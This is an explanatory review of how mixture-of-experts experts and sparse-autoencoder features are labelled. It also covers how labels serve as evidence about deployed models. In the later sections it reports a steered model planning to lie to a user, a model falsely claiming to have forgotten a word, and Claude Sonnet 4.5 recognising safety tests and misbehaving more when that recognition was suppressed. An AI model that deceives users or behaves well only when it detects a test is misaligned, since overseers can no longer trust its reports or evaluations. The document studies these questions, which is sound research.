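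Herbst and colleagues first tested whether neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary feed-forward sublayers. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense models, which use the whole sublayer for every token. For each of 58 concepts, such as nouns, LaTeX superscripts and function calls in code, they collected 5,000 tokens, balanced between examples and non-examples. They picked the k neurons whose average activations differed most between the two groups and trained a linear classifier on those neurons alone. If the classifier does well with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept.

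The mixture-of-experts models did better, and their advantage was greatest at k = 1. OLMoE, which uses about a billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses about seven billion. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, did worse than models that use a smaller share.

However, the comparison favoured the mixture-of-experts models for reasons unrelated to polysemanticity. For each concept, the researchers reported the result from the best layer, and in mixture-of-experts models from the best expert as well. OLMoE's result was therefore the best of 1,024 classifiers (16 layers of 64 experts), while the larger dense model's was the best of 32.

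They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent it, and they don't describe rebalancing the examples and non-examples of each concept afterwards. If 90 per cent of an expert's tokens are examples of the concept, a classifier that labels every token as an example gets an F1 score of 0.95. A neuron that detects superscripts well may also respond to things outside the 58 concepts. This test probably exaggerates the difference, but the conclusion may still be right, since earlier experiments with toy models found less superposition when routing was sparser.

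### Labels and their scores

If the neurons in an expert are fairly clean and the router sends the expert related text, Herbst and colleagues argue, one can label the whole expert. They chose passages by the length of the expert's weighted output, not by the router's weight alone, because the router can pick an expert that then outputs almost nothing:

1. From two million tokens of the Pile, cut into passages of 32 tokens, they kept the 40 passages in which the expert's output reached the highest peaks.
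2. Gemini 3 Flash Preview read 20 of these, with the promoted tokens, and described the expert's "computational role" in 3 to 12 words.
3. The same model then received the label, 10 more of the 40 passages, and 10 passages on which other experts in the same layer were active. It judged which ones fitted the label.

They did this for about 1,100 experts in 14 layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and labels for Qwen3 often scored above 0.9. In terms of the scorer's answers,

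F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A scorer that ignored the label and accepted all 20 passages would have 10 hits and 10 false alarms, for a score of 0.67. A score of 0.8 is therefore closer to this baseline than it looks. The 10 positive passages also came from the same top 40, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 62,500 passages in the collection.

A label can score well even if it fits many experts. In layer 4 of ERNIE, 20 of the 64 labels begin with "mid-word" or "sub-word". One is "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns, scientific terms, and specialized identifiers", and another is "Sub-word segments within scientific names, technical terminology, and complex proper nouns". Suppose all 20 experts had the same label and it was true of each. On average, about 3 of the 10 negative passages for any one of them would come from the other 19. The scorer would accept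 those 3 by mistake, and the label would score 20/23, or 0.87.

### Five labels that failed

Herbst and colleagues examined five experts whose labels had scored unusually badly. The table gives the shortened labels and the researchers' own reading of each expert.

| Expert | Label | F1 | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Word endings in names, brands and technical terms | 0.38 | Tokens after prefixes such as "up", "off" and "we" |
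| OLMoE, layer 11 | Second half of common abbreviations | 0.46 | Also completes ordinary words, file paths and web addresses |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Verbs of achievement and overcoming | 0.18 | Verbs in general, after modal verbs, adverbs or "to" |
| Qwen3, layer 24 | Connectors in philosophical, legal or logical statements | 0.30 | Explanations and causal reasoning on any subject |
| ERNIE, layer 15 | Explanation or significance after "this" or "that" | 0.18 | The same, with or without "this" or "that" |

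In several cases, the explainer had generalised from what was most common or most striking in its 20 passages. "I.e." appeared in 11 of the passages for the abbreviation expert, and "this" or "that" was the subject in 12 of the passages for the ERNIE expert. These are small dataset artifacts, since a different 20 passages might have produced a different label.

Four of the five labels were too narrow, which is the error that lowers scores most on this test. A scorer that finds only 1 of 10 positive passages gets an F1 of 0.18 even with no false positives. The test is much less sensitive to a label that fits the passages but gives the wrong reason for them.

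The label for an expert in layer 9 of OLMoE seems misleading. It reads "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African" and scored 0.88. After studying the expert more closely, the researchers concluded that it detects recurring letter patterns inside names, such as "iy", "az" and "awa", and promotes fragments that look similar. Asian and African names were common in the expert's passages, but one of its top passages was a disclaimer from the website GuruFocus, and the expert seems to respond to spelling rather than to culture or geography.

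### Prompts with a trigger and a target

Herbst and colleagues then tested 30 OLMoE experts, 10 from each of three layers, on new prompts. Gemini read each label and wrote 20 prompts with a trigger word, on which the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers checked the prompts by hand, then ranked the experts in the layer by their direct effects on the target's score:

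direct effect = (expert's weighted output, rescaled) · (target token's vector)

In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. The router left it out 80 per cent of the time on prompts written for other experts in the same layer.

That last figure is not evidence for the labels, because OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts, so the router would leave out a random expert 87.5 per cent of the time. Ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router picked the expert, because only eight are active at once. The better evidence is that the router consistently picked the experts on prompts written for them, which would happen 12.5 per cent of the time by chance, and that some ranked first. The labels can therefore predict when the router will use an expert, at least in clear cases.

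The layer 9 expert shows how such a test can support a wrong label. Its prompts included "Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited the site" and "The heavy traffic in Dhaka, Bangladesh". The expert could respond to these whether it detects non-Western names or the letter patterns common in them. The researchers would have needed Western names containing the same fragments to tell the two apart. Gemini was unlikely to generate these from the label alone, and it had also written and scored the labels, so the same mistake could affect all three steps.

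Herbst and colleagues call this test causal, but they measured only direct effects and did not ablate any experts. Most layers of a 16-layer model come after an expert in layer 4, and they could cancel the expert's direct effect or make it unnecessary.

### Narrow tasks or narrow topics

To settle the dispute over specialisation without relying on labels, Herbst and colleagues sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into groups of similar tokens, using between 10 and 5,000 groups. For each expert, they compared P, the shares of its promoted tokens that fall into each group, with Q, the average shares for its layer. With M as the midpoint of P and Q, the score is

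S = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer's average and 1 if the two have no groups in common. In late layers, scores were much higher with 5,000 groups than with 10. The researchers took this as strong evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad topics.

The increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because coarse groups can hide differences between the tokens in them. Suppose half the tokens that a layer promotes are words, 10 per cent are brackets and 40 per cent are other punctuation. One expert promotes words half the time and brackets the other half. If the only groups are words and punctuation, its score is 0. Putting brackets in their own group raises the score to about 0.3, though the expert hasn't changed. Experts with a narrow topic will usually get higher scores with more groups too. One OLMoE expert promotes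 terms from role-playing games, and its score rose from 0.11 with 10 groups to 0.42 with 5,000. The low scores with 10 groups are evidence against very broad topics, but the method can't distinguish a narrow task from a narrow topic.

The researchers also scored the tokens that each expert receives. The LaTeX expert scored only 0.065, even with 5,000 groups, so the router sends it nearly the same mix of tokens as it sends to the rest of the layer. The expert's label came from the passages on which its output vector was longest, so the label may describe only a small part of what the expert does. Its promoted tokens scored 0.35, which suggests that it also favours a narrow set of tokens on other text, but not that those tokens are closing brackets.

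### Experts that cancel or replace each other

Herbst and colleagues accept that some superposition probably remains within experts and that there could be some between them. If so, even an accurate label could be a poor guide to what the layer does. Suppose two experts are active on a token and affect the scores of a closing bracket and a comma as follows.

| | Router weight | Output: bracket, comma | Weighted output: bracket, comma |
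|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.4 | 5, 2 | 2.0, 0.8 |
| Expert B | 0.3 | −4, 3 | −1.2, 0.9 |
| Both | | | 0.8, 1.7 |

The label "promotes closing brackets" is true of expert A, which promotes them more than any other expert in this layer does. But expert B removes more than half of that effect, and together the two experts promote the comma more than the closing bracket.

An ablation could also mislead, because the router may replace the removed expert with another. Suppose a layer has three experts with router scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The router uses the top two and rescales their scores to sum to 1. The experts' outputs would raise the bracket's score by 4, 0 and 3.

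- With all three experts available, the weights are 0.625 and 0.375, and the layer adds 0.625 × 4 = 2.5 to the bracket's score.
- If a researcher removes the first expert before routing, the router picks the other two with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The layer then adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the measured effect is 1.3.
- If the researcher keeps the original routing and sets the first expert's output to zero, the layer adds nothing, and the measured effect is 2.5.

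The first ablation shows how much the model depends on having the expert available, and the second shows what the expert was contributing. Researchers who report ablating an expert need to say which of these they did.

### Experts that work on nearly everything

A few experts may receive much of a layer's routing weight whatever the topic. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded routing in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on exam questions from nine subject areas. They looked in each layer for experts that ranked consistently high in nearly all nine areas. These "standing committees" had one to five experts and received up to 70.5 per cent of a layer's routing weight.

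In the last layer of OLMoE, experts 17, 52 and 60 took 44 per cent. Expert 17 is the LaTeX expert if, as seems likely, Wang and colleagues number the layers from 1 and Herbst and colleagues from 0. It would then be among the most heavily used experts even on questions about history and law, a role its label doesn't cover.

Wang and colleagues usually recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way, and if these did, that could explain some of the similarity between subjects. When they repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, the committees were still small, but only 8 of the 28 members they report had been in the same layer's committee for exam questions. The concentration of routing on a few experts therefore seems to generalize better than the identity of those experts. Labeling a particular expert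 "used for every subject" could describe an artifact of the dataset.

Wang and colleagues blocked a committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this reduced the share of correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent. The router could still use other experts, but they did not adequately replace the blocked ones. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with blocking other experts, so some of the drop might come from forcing the router to change its choices, whichever experts are blocked.

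In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) compared removing particular experts with removing random ones. Removing 3 particular experts out of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its average score on nine benchmarks from 70.2 to 55.0, and its score on school mathematics problems from 89.6 to 42.4. When random experts were removed instead, the average was 70.4.

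The three experts are in successive early layers, and together they build up extremely large activations on a few tokens. Later attention heads use these tokens as attention sinks, which absorb much of the attention regardless of the tokens' meaning. Removing the experts sharply reduces the attention these tokens receive. A label based on the text that activates one of these experts, or on the words it promotes, would miss this role, because the expert's importance depends on what later attention layers do with its output. Su and colleagues found the same experts using several kinds of text, including code and mathematics, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one collection of text.

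### Labelling experts through features

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, labelled the experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B in a different way. They trained an SAE with about a million features on the layer's output. Because that output is a sum over experts, they could split the activation z of any active feature exactly:

z = Σ gⱼ(w · Eⱼ(x)) + b

Here w is the direction that the SAE's encoder uses to detect the feature, and b is a fixed offset. Each term in the sum is one expert's contribution. They averaged each expert's share of the positive contributions over 1.5 billion tokens and counted an expert as dominating a feature if its average share was at least 20 per cent.

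In layer 30, 62 per cent of the features had exactly one dominant expert. The largest contribution by one expert to an active feature averaged 51 per cent of the positive total, while the largest router weight averaged only 23 per cent. Routing counts are therefore a poor indicator of which expert is responsible for a feature. GPT-5.5 then labelled up to 2,000 of the features that each expert dominates, and labelled the expert using the most common words in those labels.

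Some experts had clear specialities. For one expert, 87 per cent of the sampled features concerned Java development, compared with 2 per cent for the other experts in the layer. Another specialised in front-end web code and a third in geometry. Expert 72 had two unrelated themes and got the label "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". An explainer given only the top 20 passages might detect just one theme. The tokens that the router sends to expert 72 most often are words like "the" and "of", which reveal neither theme.

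These labels sound more like topics than like the tasks Herbst and colleagues describe, though both studies cover Qwen3-30B-A3B. Part of the difference may come from the instructions. Herbst and colleagues asked for a computational role, while Zhuo and colleagues described features with noun phrases and asked what subject matter or other work the expert was "responsible for". Both kinds of label could also fit the same expert, such as one that performs a particular operation in Java code. To find out whether the two methods disagree, researchers would have to apply both to the same experts and test the labels on the same new prompts.

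Counting features can also give a misleading picture of what an expert mostly does, because a rare feature counts as much as a common one. Suppose an expert dominates nine Java features, each active on 0.001 per cent of tokens, and one comma feature active on 1 per cent. Java features make up 90 per cent of these features, but the comma feature accounts for 99 per cent of their activations.

The different ways of counting may also help explain why experts look less centralised in this study than in Wang and colleagues' work on committees. In this study, ten experts accounted for at most 30 per cent of the links between dominant experts and features in a layer. Wang and colleagues found that three experts received 51 per cent of the routing weight in a late layer of the same model.

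The method captures only part of the interaction between experts. On average, between 1.3 and 2.1 of the eight active experts made no positive contribution to an active feature, so experts do seem to offset each other, as in the bracket example. Zhuo and colleagues set negative contributions to zero because they can't observe cases in which those contributions keep a feature inactive. In the bracket example, expert A would get all the credit for a bracket feature even though expert B cancels more than half of A's contribution.

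Zhuo and colleagues' results come from one model and a text collection they chose, and GPT-5.5 both wrote the labels and judged how many features fitted each theme. The results also depend on an SAE whose features may be split or absorbed. Zhuo and colleagues predict that removing an expert will mainly affect the features it dominates, but they have not tested this.

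## Labels used as evidence about deployed models

A label can be part of the evidence about whether a deployed model is biased, deceptive or able to recognise a test. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic's work on its Claude models and a 2025 study of Llama 3.3 70B.

### Searching for worrying features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* studied Claude 3 Sonnet, which was already in public use when the paper first appeared in May 2024. The largest of the paper's three dictionaries had 34 million features, too many to read through, so the researchers searched them by entering a prompt and reading the labels of the most active features. They found the labels helpful as a kind of "variable name". For broader topics, they used several prompts and dropped features that were also active on contrasting prompts.

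The main argument for using labels here is that, although training the dictionary takes a lot of compute, each search afterwards usually takes only one or a few prompts. In a few cases, the researchers also tried finding directions without the dictionary, by subtracting the model's activations on the contrasting prompts from those on the relevant ones. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as expected. They note that such methods might do better with more examples.

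The searches turned up features for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, scam emails and biological weapons. Steering often had the effect the label suggested. Setting the secrecy feature to five times its normal maximum, for example, made the model write out a plan to lie to the user. The researchers still warned against drawing strong conclusions from the features' existence. The training text contains many stories about betrayal and killer robots, so we should expect a model to have features for them, and a model that represents lying may never lie to its users. The researchers described the features as plausibly useful for safety but said they had not shown that any of them was useful.

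The researchers were especially cautious about features that became active when someone asked the model about itself. They used questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and removed features that were also active on a question about the weather. One remaining feature had a label about AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. Others had labels about ghosts and souls, people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it, and service work. The researchers say none of this implies that the model has malicious goals or is conscious. The model might use the feature about dangerous AI, for example, when explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

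Another weakness of these labels is that the text used to train the dictionaries contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. A feature that responds to killer robots in novels could have a different role in a chat. The researchers found that features learned from text alone also responded to matching images, which is some reason for optimism. A more direct check would be to relabel the same features using only chat transcripts and compare the two sets of labels.

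### A word the model could not forget

In one case, the researchers could confirm what a label had suggested. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and the model said it had, though a transformer can't forget on request. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before it answered. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget information. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

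Even without the label, the first answer was clearly untrue, because the steered model could still produce the word. The label helped by drawing attention to a feature the researchers say they might not have thought to look for.

The example doesn't show that the feature can detect deception. An impossible request may count as a dilemma whether or not the answer is honest. Researchers could test this by recording the feature's activity before many true and false answers, including answers to similar requests the model can carry out, such as a request not to mention the word again. If the feature were as active before true answers as before false ones, it would be detecting awkward requests rather than deception.

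Even a fairly accurate detector could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers are deceptive, and a feature is active before 90 per cent of the deceptive answers and 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 answers, a detector based on that feature would flag 90 deceptive ones and 495 others, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

### "Gender bias awareness"

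A feature in the largest of the three dictionaries responds to text about the balance of men and women in different professions, and the researchers described it as "gender bias awareness". They asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model's suggestions used both "she" and "he". When they set the feature to five times its maximum, the model used only "she" and "her" in its examples and added that nursing had historically been a female-dominated profession.

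Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports a larger test of this feature and 28 others related to social bias and politics. Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) gives the same identification number for the gender feature and repeats the nurse prompt. To find a safe range of steering strengths, the researchers first measured the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge exam. Accuracy stayed largely intact between −5 and 5 for all 29 features but fell sharply with stronger steering. They then measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that tests whether a model's answers follow social stereotypes.

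Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent, although a reader might expect the label to mean less bias. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have overemphasised gender, which the benchmark would count as bias. Anthropic also warns that automatic labels describe the topic of the text that activates a feature and may not show in which direction the feature pushes the output.

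The feature's top examples fit this explanation. One is a statement that female nurses outnumber male nurses by about ten to one, and another describes a job as traditionally "a women's job". Sentences like these could come from a complaint about inequality or from someone repeating a stereotype. "The balance of men and women in different jobs" would have been a safer label, because it leaves out the writer's attitude.

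The same change raised the age bias score by 13 per cent, which a reader would not predict from either label. Features for political views also had effects beyond those their labels described. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that opposed abortion or immigration as the steering strength rose from −5 to 5.

| Label | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
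|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality and independence | +18 | +24 |

The pro-life feature changed the answers about immigration far more than a feature about immigration did (3.9 points), although it did not seem active on text about immigration. This may be because opinions on the two subjects often go together in the training text. The feature might respond only to arguments against abortion but push the model towards conservative views in general. Steering it while asking about taxes or gun control would show how far the effect extends.

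The neutrality result also has two possible explanations. The share of anti-abortion answers rose from 32 to 50 per cent, which Anthropic takes as a sign of neutrality. A model that picked one of two answers at random would also reach 50 per cent, and the questions have no correct answer that would separate the two cases. The model's stable exam scores make it unlikely that it was answering everything at random, but it may still have answered political questions that way.

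The evidence is better for a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance". Steering it upwards tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, while the model's accuracy on the same questions held steady. Random answers would have lowered accuracy as well as bias scores. The label led researchers to a feature with a useful effect, which they could confirm without relying on the label.

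Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. They also steered the model while it was reading the question, so a feature could have changed how the model interpreted the question as well as how it answered. In limited experiments, changing the model's instructions produced side effects similar to those from steering. This suggests that some of the unexpected effects reflect links between the model's opinions and would appear whatever method was used to change those opinions.

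Ronge and colleagues point out that Anthropic uses steering both to control models and to confirm that its labels are right. The nurse example could easily be taken as confirmation, because the steered model talked about gender and jobs. Only a benchmark showed that the feature pushed scores in the opposite direction from what its label suggests, and that it also affected answers about age.

### Features for recognising a test

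Before releasing a model, developers often test it with honeypots, invented scenarios that give it an opportunity to misbehave. If the model recognises the scenario as a test, it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in 2025.

Part of the evidence came from SAE features. According to the summary of the experiments in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", became active more often over the later stages of training. The news site Transformer reports in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that such features were active on a series of emails designed to lead the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed the features, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

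Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which describes the company's tests of the model, concludes that the model's internal recognition of tests grew during training and influences some of its behaviour, even when the model doesn't mention it. To measure how much the features explained, the researchers averaged each feature's activity over the tokens of a honeypot transcript and added up the averages. They then checked how well this total separated transcripts in which the model mentioned a test from those in which it didn't, and whether it separated good behaviour from bad among transcripts with no such mention. The total did only slightly better than chance on both.

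A feature could pass the first of these checks simply by responding to the words the model uses to mention a test. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the prompts. The totals still predicted the model's behaviour a little better than chance, which Anthropic considers some evidence that the features help cause that behaviour. However, a model's activations on a given prompt are practically the same every time, so this version can only compare different prompts. A clumsily written scenario might activate the features and also make the model mention a test, without the features causing the mention.

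The suppression experiment is better evidence of a cause, but its interpretation depends on the labels. A feature labelled "AI safety" may respond to the idea of a test, to the idea that an AI system shouldn't harm people, or to both. Suppressing the second idea could worsen behaviour even if the model never represented the situation as a test. Anthropic accepts a related possibility, that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. It says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism and that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the results.

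Steering random features equally strongly would provide a baseline, since only misbehaviour beyond what that causes can count as evidence about test recognition. Suppressing the labelled features in scenarios realistic enough that the model shows no sign of recognising a test would provide a second comparison. If misbehaviour increased just as much there, the features would be affecting the model's behaviour in some other way.

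Anthropic also concludes that the model behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and usually better, no matter how it suppressed the features and other internal signs of test recognition. This reassuring conclusion relies on the labels too. If the suppression left some of the model's recognition in place, that may be why it kept behaving well. The drop in mentions of a test shows that the suppression had an effect, but not that it was complete.

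Anthropic combined features with other ways of probing and altering the model's activations, rather than relying on labels alone. It recommends examining a model's internals as a standard part of safety testing before release. It also says developers need more realistic tests, because even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived ones would not be enough.

### Deception features and claims of experience

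Labels have also played a part in the debate over how to interpret a language model's statements about its own consciousness. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus and to keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked it to answer honestly whether it was conscious in that moment.

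Before each trial, the researchers picked two to four features with labels about deception or role-play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". They suppressed the features in 50 trials and amplified them in another 50. The model said it was conscious in 96 per cent of the trials with suppressed features and 16 per cent of those with amplified features.

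Amplifying role-play features made the model less likely to say it was conscious. One would expect the opposite if the model had been playing a part when it said so, so Berg and colleagues suggest that it may instead be playing a part when it denies having experiences. They don't claim that current models are conscious, but they warn that training models to deny experience could teach them that describing their internal states truthfully is deceptive, which would make them harder to monitor.

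The researchers ran several checks with the same features. In one, they replaced the self-referential prompt with a request to write about the history of Rome, a request for ideas about consciousness, or no introduction. In another, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They also tried five kinds of content that developers train models to avoid, to see whether suppressing the features simply undid that training. The table includes the two kinds of content on which the scores differed most.

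| Measure | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of experience, self-referential prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Reports of experience, each of the other three prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |
| Toxic content, rated from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Political content, rated from 1 to 5 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

The content ratings support one of their conclusions, that suppressing the features did not remove the model's trained restraint in general. With the features suppressed, all five ratings stayed at or close to the minimum. Amplifying the features raised the ratings for toxic and political content, though with only 20 trials for each kind.

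The TruthfulQA results are weaker evidence that the features control honesty. The model's answers were more truthful with the features suppressed than with them amplified, but even with suppression, more than half were untruthful. There is also no score for the unsteered model, so the whole gap could come from amplification making the answers worse.

The main objection is that suppressing these features did not lead the model to report experiences after the other prompts, as it should have if suppression simply made the model more honest about having them. Berg and colleagues argue that the self-referential prompt puts the model into a special state, and that the reports describe this state. It is equally possible that the features have a different effect after that prompt. The prompt leads the model to write in a meditative style, and the features might affect whether it continues in that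 style or returns to a standard disclaimer.

With the features amplified, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as a fabrication. These answers suggest that the features may instead have made it write about deception and artificiality, much as the coffee feature made Llama 3.1 8B write about coffee. If so, the labels correctly describe a topic, but the denials are not evidence of whether the model was being deceptive.

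Berg and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model might imitate human descriptions of experience from its training text without representing this as role-play. Features for role-play would then not be involved. They say they can't rule out a partial loss of the training that teaches models to deny consciousness, and that testing this would require models without that training.

Their checks don't include steering unrelated features by the same amount, which would show whether the effect is specific to features with these labels. Researchers could also record whether the deception features are active when the unsteered model denies being conscious. If they were usually inactive, it would be hard to argue that the denials depend on them. To test the labels, researchers could give the model a secret to keep or a false statement to defend, then compare the features' activity during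 that task with their activity in honest answers and in stories about liars. A feature that was active only in the stories would be poor evidence about the model's own honesty.
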